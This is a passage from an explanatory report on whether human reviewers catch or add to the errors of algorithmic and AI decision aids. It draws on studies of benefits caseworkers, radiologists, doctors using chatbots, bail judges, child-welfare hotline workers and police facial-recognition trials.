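Reviewing only the flagged claims turns the loss of 39 into a small gain and takes a tenth of the time. This works because the software is only 88% accurate on those claims, which is below the caseworker's break-even point of 91%. The flags have to identify claims that the software is more likely to get wrong. A random 100 claims would contain about 2 errors. The caseworker would correct 1 of them but wrongly change 4.9 correct decisions.

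The drawback is that no one looks at the other 8 errors, because the software gave no warning about them. Even a perfect reviewer could correct only 12 of the 20.

Chohlas-Wood simulated a similar choice using federal audit records. Here the errors were the caseworkers' own, and an experienced colleague checked their decisions before any money went out. One method used a statistical model to rank cases by risk, so the reviewer knew which file to open but not where to look in it. The other used AI to flag a specific discrepancy, such as wages that did not match a payslip. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags.

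That result depends heavily on Chohlas-Wood's assumptions. The AI is assumed to flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents, and 80% of its flags are assumed to be real errors. Reviewers are assumed to spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors they check. At these rates, a reviewer corrects one error about every eight minutes. A false flag wastes five minutes but never leads the reviewer to make a correct payment wrong, so *f* is effectively zero. Chohlas-Wood also notes that AI's ability to find such errors is largely unproven, and assumes that it cannot detect income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

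### What if the reviewer changes with the software?

The biggest assumption in the worked examples, that *s* and *f* stay the same as the software improves, is probably false. A caseworker who sees that the software is nearly always right may override it less. If her false override rate fell from 5% to 1% and she still caught half of the errors, her review of the 98% accurate software would roughly break even. But the same trust could make her miss more errors. If her catch rate also fell to 20%, she would correct 4 errors and spoil about 10 correct decisions. In the extreme case, she would approve everything and her review would change nothing.

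Better software may also leave errors that are harder to spot. If an update fixes all the obvious mistakes, the caseworker can catch a smaller share of the errors than before, even though she is just as careful.

Her catch rate can't be inferred from how well she decides claims by herself. Suppose she gets 90% of claims right without the software. If her errors were unrelated to the software's, she would be right on about 18 of the 20 claims that it gets wrong. But if the same confusing payslips cause both to make errors, she could be wrong on all 20 and still be 90% accurate overall. Seeing the software's answer first may also change her judgements, a possibility researchers have tested with radiologists reading mammograms.

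Some evidence suggests that people and AI often make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that their diagnostic errors differed systematically, so each could compensate for the other. The study used written case descriptions rather than patients, and the best results came from combining the judgements of several people and several AI systems. A lone caseworker who has already seen the software's answer is in a weaker position to correct its errors.

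If she ignored the software and decided every claim herself, the office's accuracy would be her own, *h*, and the change from the software's accuracy, *a*, would be *h* − *a*. This is negative whenever the software is more accurate than she is. To improve on more accurate software, she has to know when to override it, which is a different skill from deciding claims well.

### Evidence from 106 experiments

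*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of how people and AI performed together before the spread of chatbots. It includes original experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and reported enough statistics to calculate effect sizes. The review narrowed 5,126 papers to 74, with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

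To compare such different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Researchers usually treat 0.2 as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one.

| People and AI together, compared with | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
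| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination's advantage over AI alone was not statistically significant, but this average combines two opposite results. When the AI alone was better than people alone, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (−0.53). When people alone were better, the combination did far better than the AI alone (+2.20) and also better than people alone (+0.46).

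Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, and Malone gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. This is plausible, but the break-even formula alone explains part of the pattern, because a weaker AI leaves more errors to correct. The formula does not explain why the combination also outperformed the people working alone.

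Their two examples come from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023), which tested crowdworkers in groups of about 25.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The "AI" was a set of prepared answers, of which 22 out of 30 (73%) were correct for every participant, although Cabrera et al. told participants that it was 90% accurate. For fake reviews, the formula shows how accuracy could fall from 73% to 69%. For example, participants could have corrected a quarter of the AI's errors and changed 15% of its correct answers to wrong ones, although other combinations would give the same result.

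Cabrera et al. found that seeing the AI's answers helped people significantly only when they were also warned where the AI was weak. Participants judged whether 30 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the warnings covered ten of them. For example, participants were told that the AI was right about only 40% of very short reviews and 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Reversing the AI's answer on all ten reviews with warnings and accepting it on the rest would have given 26 correct answers out of 30, or 87%. But participants did not do significantly better on those ten. They gained mainly by following the AI more on the other 20.

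The warnings worked better in a bird identification task. Participants who saw only the AI's answers were worse at telling two kinds of woodpecker apart than people with no AI, and the warnings removed this disadvantage. A third task, classifying satellite images, fits the general pattern less well. People were about 90% accurate alone, far better than the AI, but working with it did not significantly change their accuracy.

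### Decisions, drafts and newer studies

The average loss comes from decision tasks (−0.27). In creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (+0.19). This gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from creative tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often has routine parts that a person can leave to the AI, but in most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person had the final say.

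Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, the AI classified the images for which its confidence was higher than the confidence predicted for a person, and people classified the rest. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. This is like sending the caseworker only the doubtful claims. But dividing the work does not always help. In another of the three experiments, people who edited AI summaries produced worse summaries than people who wrote their own.

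The results also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular office. Nearly 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better party came from something other than sampling error. Newer experiments looked better, with an average of −0.56 for those published in 2020 and +0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2022 and 2023 studies together show no overall effect.

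Another reason for caution is that few participants had a chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Results tended to be better in those conditions, although the evidence was tentative. When participants saw explanations of the AI's answers but got no feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When participants got both explanations and feedback, the combination seemed to do better (+0.3), but the interval around that estimate included zero.

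No experiment in the set directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. If feedback does matter, the benefits office has a problem, because the caseworker may learn that she wrongly refused someone only months later, if he appeals, and may never hear about a wrong payment.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team's successor to the earlier review, is updated automatically as new papers appear. It includes only experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments shrinks the second difference to −0.20.

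This makes it less likely that the 2024 result was specific to older AI. But AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check and not a formal test of reliability. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the newest models.

### Better than the person, or better than the AI?

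Which of the two main comparisons an office should use depends on the decision it faces. If people make the decisions today and the office is considering giving them AI, it should compare people using AI with people alone. In the fake-review experiment, AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%, so it was worth having. If the office already uses AI and is considering adding human review, it should compare the combination with the AI alone. In the same experiment, accuracy fell from 73% with the AI alone to 69% with the combination, so on accuracy alone the human review was not worth adding.

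A provider could truthfully advertise the first result. A regulator who used it to justify compulsory human review would be making the wrong comparison, because the claim that review lowers risk is about the effect of adding a person to the AI. But the first comparison is the relevant one if the law, or a moral objection to automated decisions, rules out using the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out in their 2024 review that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when they lower average accuracy.

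Most studies don't test the AI alone, so they can't show whether a human reviewer improves on it. In *AutoAnalysis*, only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, come from experiments that did. In medicine, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies that compared clinicians using language models with clinicians working without them. Only a few of these also tested the model alone, and in those, adding a clinician did not always improve on the model's performance.

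An office could test this by giving the same files to the software, to caseworkers and to the two together. It would first have to establish the right answers, perhaps by re-examining a random sample of cases and interviewing the claimants again, as SNAP auditors do. If the software is accurate, the reviewer is hard to assess because there are few errors for her to catch. At 98% accuracy, 1,000 files contain only 20 errors. If the caseworker corrected 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate would run from about 27% to 73%. The break-even false override rate, at which she adds as many errors as she corrects, would then be between about 0.6% and 1.5%, so if she wrongly overrode 1% of the correct decisions, the office could not tell whether her review was helping.

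## How often do doctors catch the errors of medical AI?

Researchers can measure how often doctors catch AI errors by planting errors in cases whose right answer they know. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues did this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' experience.

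| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. Inexperienced radiologists corrected about one wrong suggestion in five, and very experienced ones corrected fewer than half. All three groups also changed nearly a fifth or more of the correct suggestions to wrong ones, as the middle column shows.

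At these rates, the radiologists were poor reviewers even of a system whose suggestions were right on only 70% of the last 40 mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists would have been right on about 62% of them and very experienced ones on about 71%. By the break-even condition, even the very experienced group would have made the results worse if the system had been more than about 72% accurate and their own rates had stayed the same. Not every wrong rating would have harmed a patient, though, because some neighbouring categories on the scale lead to the same follow-up.

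### What a simulated system can show

Sánchez treats the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how often they follow it in hospitals. The AI advice in the experiment was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than systems in clinical use are, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings.

Because of these differences, inexperienced radiologists might catch a larger or smaller share of errors than 20% in practice. When errors are rarer, a radiologist has less reason to be suspicious, so she might miss more of them. But with a real patient, she might take longer, look at earlier images or ask a colleague, and so catch more.

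The percentages also compare right advice with wrong advice, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. Sánchez describes a smaller experiment that does, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as reassurance. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only ten readers and the cases were deliberately chosen to include many AI errors.

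Some of this may not be specific to AI. In another experiment in the same review, researchers gave doctors identical wrong advice and said it came from either an AI or a human expert. The doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A hospital that replaced the AI with a second doctor might therefore have the same problem whenever the second doctor was wrong.

### Wrong advice from a chatbot

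A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it again. But a chatbot gives a whole diagnosis with reasons, and Sánchez suggests that checking these takes much the same reasoning as making a diagnosis independently.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors had access to the original recommendations, and the other half to versions in which the researchers had put deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

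| Average over six cases | Original advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because both groups received the same advice on the other three cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the doctors given altered advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong, or about 54% using the adjusted difference.

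That catch rate is much higher than the radiologists', but it may be an overestimate. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the rest never saw its wrong advice.

Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained doctors remained vulnerable but not whether the training helped. Qazi and colleagues also had no group without AI, so they could not tell whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included this comparison. Participants were far more likely to decide correctly when the AI's advice was right, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

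Some of the same researchers in Pakistan then tested a remedy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors received advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as well as a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

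This is promising, but the score covers all six cases, so the doctors may have rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice, or both. The traffic light also works only if the other models detect the error, and they might make the same one.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In an earlier trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

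### Mistakes the doctor would have made anyway

When a doctor and an AI give the same wrong diagnosis, the doctor may have copied the AI or made the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tried to distinguish the two by running the AI in every consultation but hiding its suggestions in some.

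Thirteen family doctors in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose answers came from a language model. The cases were deliberately difficult. The researchers randomly assigned whether doctors could see the AI's suggestions, which were visible in 140 consultations and hidden in 120. They asked doctors not to use other diagnostic aids in any consultation.

The AI's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and their first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of these (57%). It was also wrong in 47 of the consultations where doctors could not see it, and they made the same mistake in 19 of these (40%). Doctors would therefore probably have made many of the same mistakes without seeing the AI's suggestion. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3 to +37.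 This may be a sign of over-reliance, but it could also be due to chance.

The published counts also allow a rough calculation of how often the doctors' first diagnosis was right.

| AI's main suggestion | Doctors right, suggestion hidden | Doctors right, suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| All consultations | 61 of 120 (51%) | 79 of 140 (56%) |

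The figures for wrong suggestions come from subtraction and depend on the researchers having counted a match whenever the doctor and the AI were both right. If they did, seeing the AI's suggestion made doctors about 18 points more accurate when the suggestion was right and about 18 points less accurate when it was wrong. Doctors did slightly better overall because the AI was right more often than wrong.

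That small overall improvement in the first diagnosis was not statistically significant. For the main result, doctors could give up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it. Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between the assisted doctors and the AI alone.

The comparison probably favors the AI, since a family doctor can normally look things up or ask a colleague. The paper also lists the company that makes the system as an affiliation. In an exploratory analysis, AI assistance improved accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and reduced it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. However, the researchers defined difficulty by how badly unassisted doctors had done, so chance errors by those doctors could have exaggerated the benefit in the hardest cases.

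### Does experience protect doctors?

Very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong AI suggestions as inexperienced ones but still missed more than half. Studies of language models provide better evidence on how experience changes the benefit doctors get from AI than on how it changes the share of errors they catch.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital on rare blood diseases. The group included seven doctors who had recently finished their residency, seven attending physicians in other specialties, seven attending haematologists and seven consultant haematologists. Each doctor diagnosed five cases from real admission records three times, first unaided, then after seeing ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and finally after reading the model's reasoning.

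The two groups without specialist experience improved significantly after seeing the list and no longer differed significantly from the haematologists. The haematologists did not improve significantly, partly because they started at a higher level. No group answered a second time without AI, so some of the improvement might have come from thinking about the case again.

The gains largely disappeared when the list did not contain the right diagnosis, which Yu and colleagues called a biased response. The odds that a doctor's answer would stay the same or get worse were about 46 times higher with such a list, but the confidence interval ran from about 6 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is almost unknown. Part of the effect also comes from how it was measured, since a list without the right diagnosis gives doctors little help in improving their answer. The result counts unchanged and worse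 answers together, so it does not show how often the AI misled doctors who had been right.

Reading the model's reasoning did not solve the problem. The doctors rated the faulty lists as less useful, but only after they had learned the true diagnosis, so their ratings do not show that they had noticed the errors before then.

A hospital with no haematologist has the most to gain from the AI's suggestions, but it probably also has the fewest people who can recognise when all ten are wrong.

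### AI in a national screening programme

The Swedish MASAI trial measured what happens to patients when radiologists use a real AI system that is usually right, whereas the experiments with planted errors measure what happens when AI is wrong. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's breast-screening programme. In the trial, the AI system's assessment of each woman's cancer risk determined whether one or two radiologists read her mammograms. The system also helped them detect suspicious areas.

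The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, and excluded 19 from the analysis. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The cancer detection and workload figures below come from an earlier analysis of the same women.

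| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44% lower | Baseline |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include cancers the radiologists missed and cancers that grew later. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly clears. The AI group found more cancers without more false alarms.

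Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI support only if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result met the test, but it does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The trial in effect calculated sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those and interval cancers. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early might save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

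In the MASAI trial, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. This is somewhat reassuring, because in-situ cancers are more likely to be harmless. But the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused problems. When its final results came out, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported any, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

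MASAI makes the right comparison for a hospital that already has two radiologists read every mammogram. It does not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group was screened by AI alone. It also did not measure how often radiologists followed the AI when its assessment was wrong.

### How AI can help even when doctors follow its mistakes

The results of MASAI and of the experiments with wrong advice are compatible. Suppose that 100 women have breast cancer and the AI flags 90 of the cancers. At the rates from the eye-tracking experiment, a radiologist would find 71% of the ten missed cancers when working alone, but only 39% when using the AI. Suppose also that the AI's flags raise her detection rate for the other 90 from 75% to 85%. She would then find about 80 of the 100 cancers with the AI, compared with about 75 without it.

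| Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 that the AI flags | 67.5 | 76.5 | +9.0 |
| 10 that the AI misses | 7.1 | 3.9 | −3.2 |
| All 100 | 74.6 | 80.4 | +5.8 |

With the AI, the doctor is much worse at finding the cancers it misses, but she finds about six more cancers overall. If it missed more than about 24 of the 100 cancers, she would do better without it. A doctor who catches few of the AI's errors can therefore still get better results with it, if those errors are rare enough and its right answers help with cases the doctor would have missed.

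MASAI also reserved second readings for women at higher risk, much as the benefits office could send its caseworker only the doubtful claims. This puts a woman at a disadvantage if she has cancer but the AI rates her as low risk. Only one radiologist examines her mammogram instead of two, and the low rating may make that radiologist less suspicious.

A randomised colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, which Sánchez also reviews, provides similar evidence. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when AI flagged possible growths during the examination, compared with 40.4% without it. Much of the gain came from small growths. The trial did not measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer or whether doctors lose skill when they rely on AI.

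### Errors that one doctor cannot see

A doctor may not be able to judge from her own patients how often an AI system is wrong. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

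A doctor who receives an alert can examine the patient and decide that the alert is false. After many false alerts, she may reasonably start to pay less attention to them, although about one in eight is real. When the model misses a case, she gets no alert. She may still diagnose the patient from other signs, but she sees too few cases to know that the model misses most of them. The researchers could find this only by comparing the model's alerts with the outcomes of thousands of patients.

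## What happens when judges, caseworkers and police review algorithmic advice?

Many decisions by judges and caseworkers remove the evidence that would show whether they were right, whereas a biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong. If a judge jails a defendant before trial even though a risk score rated him safe to release, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. If a child-welfare agency does not investigate a hotline call, its staff may never learn what was happening in that home.

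Suppose a score rates 100 defendants as low risk, and the judge releases 80 of them and detains 20. Of the 80 released, 8 miss a hearing or commit a new offence. The court's records don't show how many of the 20 detained would have done the same if released. Following the score could therefore have led to anywhere from 8 failures, in which case all 20 detentions were mistakes, to 28.

A forecast is also harder to check than a diagnosis. If a score gives 100 people a 20% chance of reoffending and 20 of them reoffend, the score was accurate. But a judge who happened to detain those 20 would seem to have corrected 20 errors in the scoring.

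Officials may also have good reasons to depart from an accurate score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that a child-welfare worker has to consider the agency's resources and any recent investigation of the family as well as the risk to the child. An override may therefore serve an aim other than predicting risk, but a count of correct predictions would treat it as a mistake.

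### Do judges improve on a risk score?

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked crowdworkers to read short descriptions of defendants and predict who would miss court or be arrested again. They used past cases in which the court had released the defendant, so the outcomes were known. Participants who saw a risk assessment still predicted less accurately than the assessment alone, and they judged both their own accuracy and the assessment's poorly. The assessment also led them to raise their risk estimates more for Black defendants and lower them more for white ones. But the crowdworkers were not judges, and the short descriptions gave them little information to add to the algorithm's prediction.

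Judges know more about the defendant than the algorithm does. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and they often override the recommendation. The law requires them to consider only the risk of misconduct (failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime), so they have less room than most officials to pursue other aims.

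The city assigns judges to defendants almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how much misconduct there would be if every defendant were released. Suppose that judges who release 70% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct from 10% of those they release, judges who release 80% see 11%, and judges who release 90% see 12%. Extending this trend suggests that a judge who released all of them would see about 13%. The researchers used such estimates to work out what would have happened if the algorithm had made every decision. They compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that being strict or lenient did not by itself make a judge look better or worse.

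On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to flip a coin when they departed from the algorithm. These figures depend on the extrapolation, but Angelova and colleagues found similar results with several extrapolation methods and definitions of misconduct.

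A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the algorithm. Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment, which rates a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a crime and committing a violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no upfront payment. The judge saw the assessment in randomly chosen cases.

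Randomisation partly solves the problem of unseen outcomes. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants. The judge gives signature bonds to 560 people who go on to behave well without the assessment, and to 580 with it. Because defendants were assigned at random, each half should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. The judge must therefore have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on about 20 fewer people with the assessment, although nobody can identify them individually.

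*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a trial in which seeing an algorithm's assessment did not make a judge's cash-bail decisions more accurate. It also reports that algorithms alone would have done worse than the judge, though this comparison is less direct because the assessment never decided a case without the judge.

The two studies may not conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so the algorithm only had to rank defendants well. Imai and colleagues counted correct decisions, so an algorithm could also do badly by recommending cash bail too often. The studies also covered different courts and algorithms. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that algorithmic aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

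Even the judge's decision only roughly predicts who goes free. *Triage Score* (2026), which uses another randomised trial in Utah, notes that a defendant may stay in jail despite a judge's release order because he broke the conditions of his release on other charges.

### When judges have other aims

Judges have more freedom at sentencing to pursue aims that a risk score leaves out. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

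The score influenced the judges' decisions. In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off for a low-risk rating, who were otherwise much alike. Judges were 6 percentage points less likely to lock up those who just qualified for the rating than those who just missed it. But they diverted fewer than half of all the defendants recommended for diversion based on their scores.

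The score was also a weak predictor. In a random pair of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the reoffender had the higher risk score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stevenson and Doleac built their own model with much more information and reached only 59%. A judge would therefore not have lost much by disregarding the score.

Stevenson and Doleac's online appendix shows that judges' departures from the score varied with defendants' age and race. Among defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge, young people received sentences about 23% shorter than older people, and Black defendants received sentences about 13% longer than others. A simple count of overrides would not distinguish between these departures. But courts have long been lenient with the young because they consider them less culpable, whereas no purpose of sentencing justifies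 a longer sentence for being Black.

Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest that if judges had strictly followed the score, incarceration would have fallen but young people would have received longer sentences. Whether the judges' discretion did harm overall therefore depends partly on how much leniency toward the young should count, which no measure of predictive accuracy can determine.

The wording of the advice matters as well as its content. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Adding recommendations changed the decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an article on the research.

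One explanation is that a recommendation makes leniency less risky for the judge. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have. A judge who followed a recommendation for leniency can cite it if the person reoffends. The benefits office might see a similar effect if it replaced a score of 87 with the word "refuse". The caseworker would know nothing more about the claim, but she might find it easier to refuse and harder to explain why she had not.

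### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence that officials can catch an algorithm's errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to score each call from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home reached 18, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

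Because of the fault, some database searches returned zeros instead of the family's real records, so the tool displayed scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate.

| Calls | Share that workers investigated |
|---|---|
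| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low because of an error | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, not too low | About 30% |
| All calls with the mandatory label | 66% |
| Calls with the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |

The workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. They investigated about the same share of calls that should have had the mandatory label, whatever score they saw. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. When workers investigated a call whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, the county offered the family services more than half the time, compared with 15% for the other calls in that range. The county could not make the same check on families it never visited.

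Scores that were too high caused more trouble. Workers investigated 57% of the calls mistakenly given the mandatory label, only nine percentage points below the rate for all calls with that label. For most scores below the top range, overestimates had little clear effect on their decisions.

These workers rejected 43% of the mistaken labels and somewhat under 34% of the correct ones. Rejecting a correct label is not necessarily an error, because the label only indicates a high risk that the child will be removed from home. A worker who closes a correctly labelled call may know that a colleague visited the family last week. By the standard applied to radiologists, which counts every such rejection as an error, these workers would look like poor reviewers, and under the break-even formula their review would do harm unless the labels were wrong very often.

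De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed past decisions, so they could not vary the workers' information or authority to see which mattered. The study is also limited because most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones. But the workers were making real decisions about children and did not know that anyone would later compare those decisions with corrected scores.

### Facial recognition in London

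Police officers who review facial recognition matches have much less information to work with. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition and reported the results in 2019. The software compared the faces of passers-by on camera with a list of wanted people. When it found a possible match, officers looked at the two images and decided whether to stop the person.

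The software produced 42 matches in these trials. Officers rejected 16 and believed 26. Of those 26 people, they lost four in the crowd and stopped the other 22. An identity check showed that eight of those 22 matches were right and 14 were wrong.

Officers did not stop the people in the 16 matches they rejected, so nobody knows whether any of them were wanted. At most, the officers caught 53% of the software's errors. That figure assumes that all 16 rejected matches were wrong and that the four people lost in the crowd were correct matches, in which case the software made 30 errors and the officers caught 16. The real rate could have been much lower.

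Facial recognition has improved since those trials, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current software is wrong, but the officers' difficulty may persist. They had to decide before the person walked away, and they were checking the same two faces the software had compared. Asking for identification gave them independent evidence, but only after they had stopped someone who might be innocent. Relying on a match without such evidence can lead to worse harm, as it did in a wrongful arrest in Detroit.

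### Following advice that fits a stereotype

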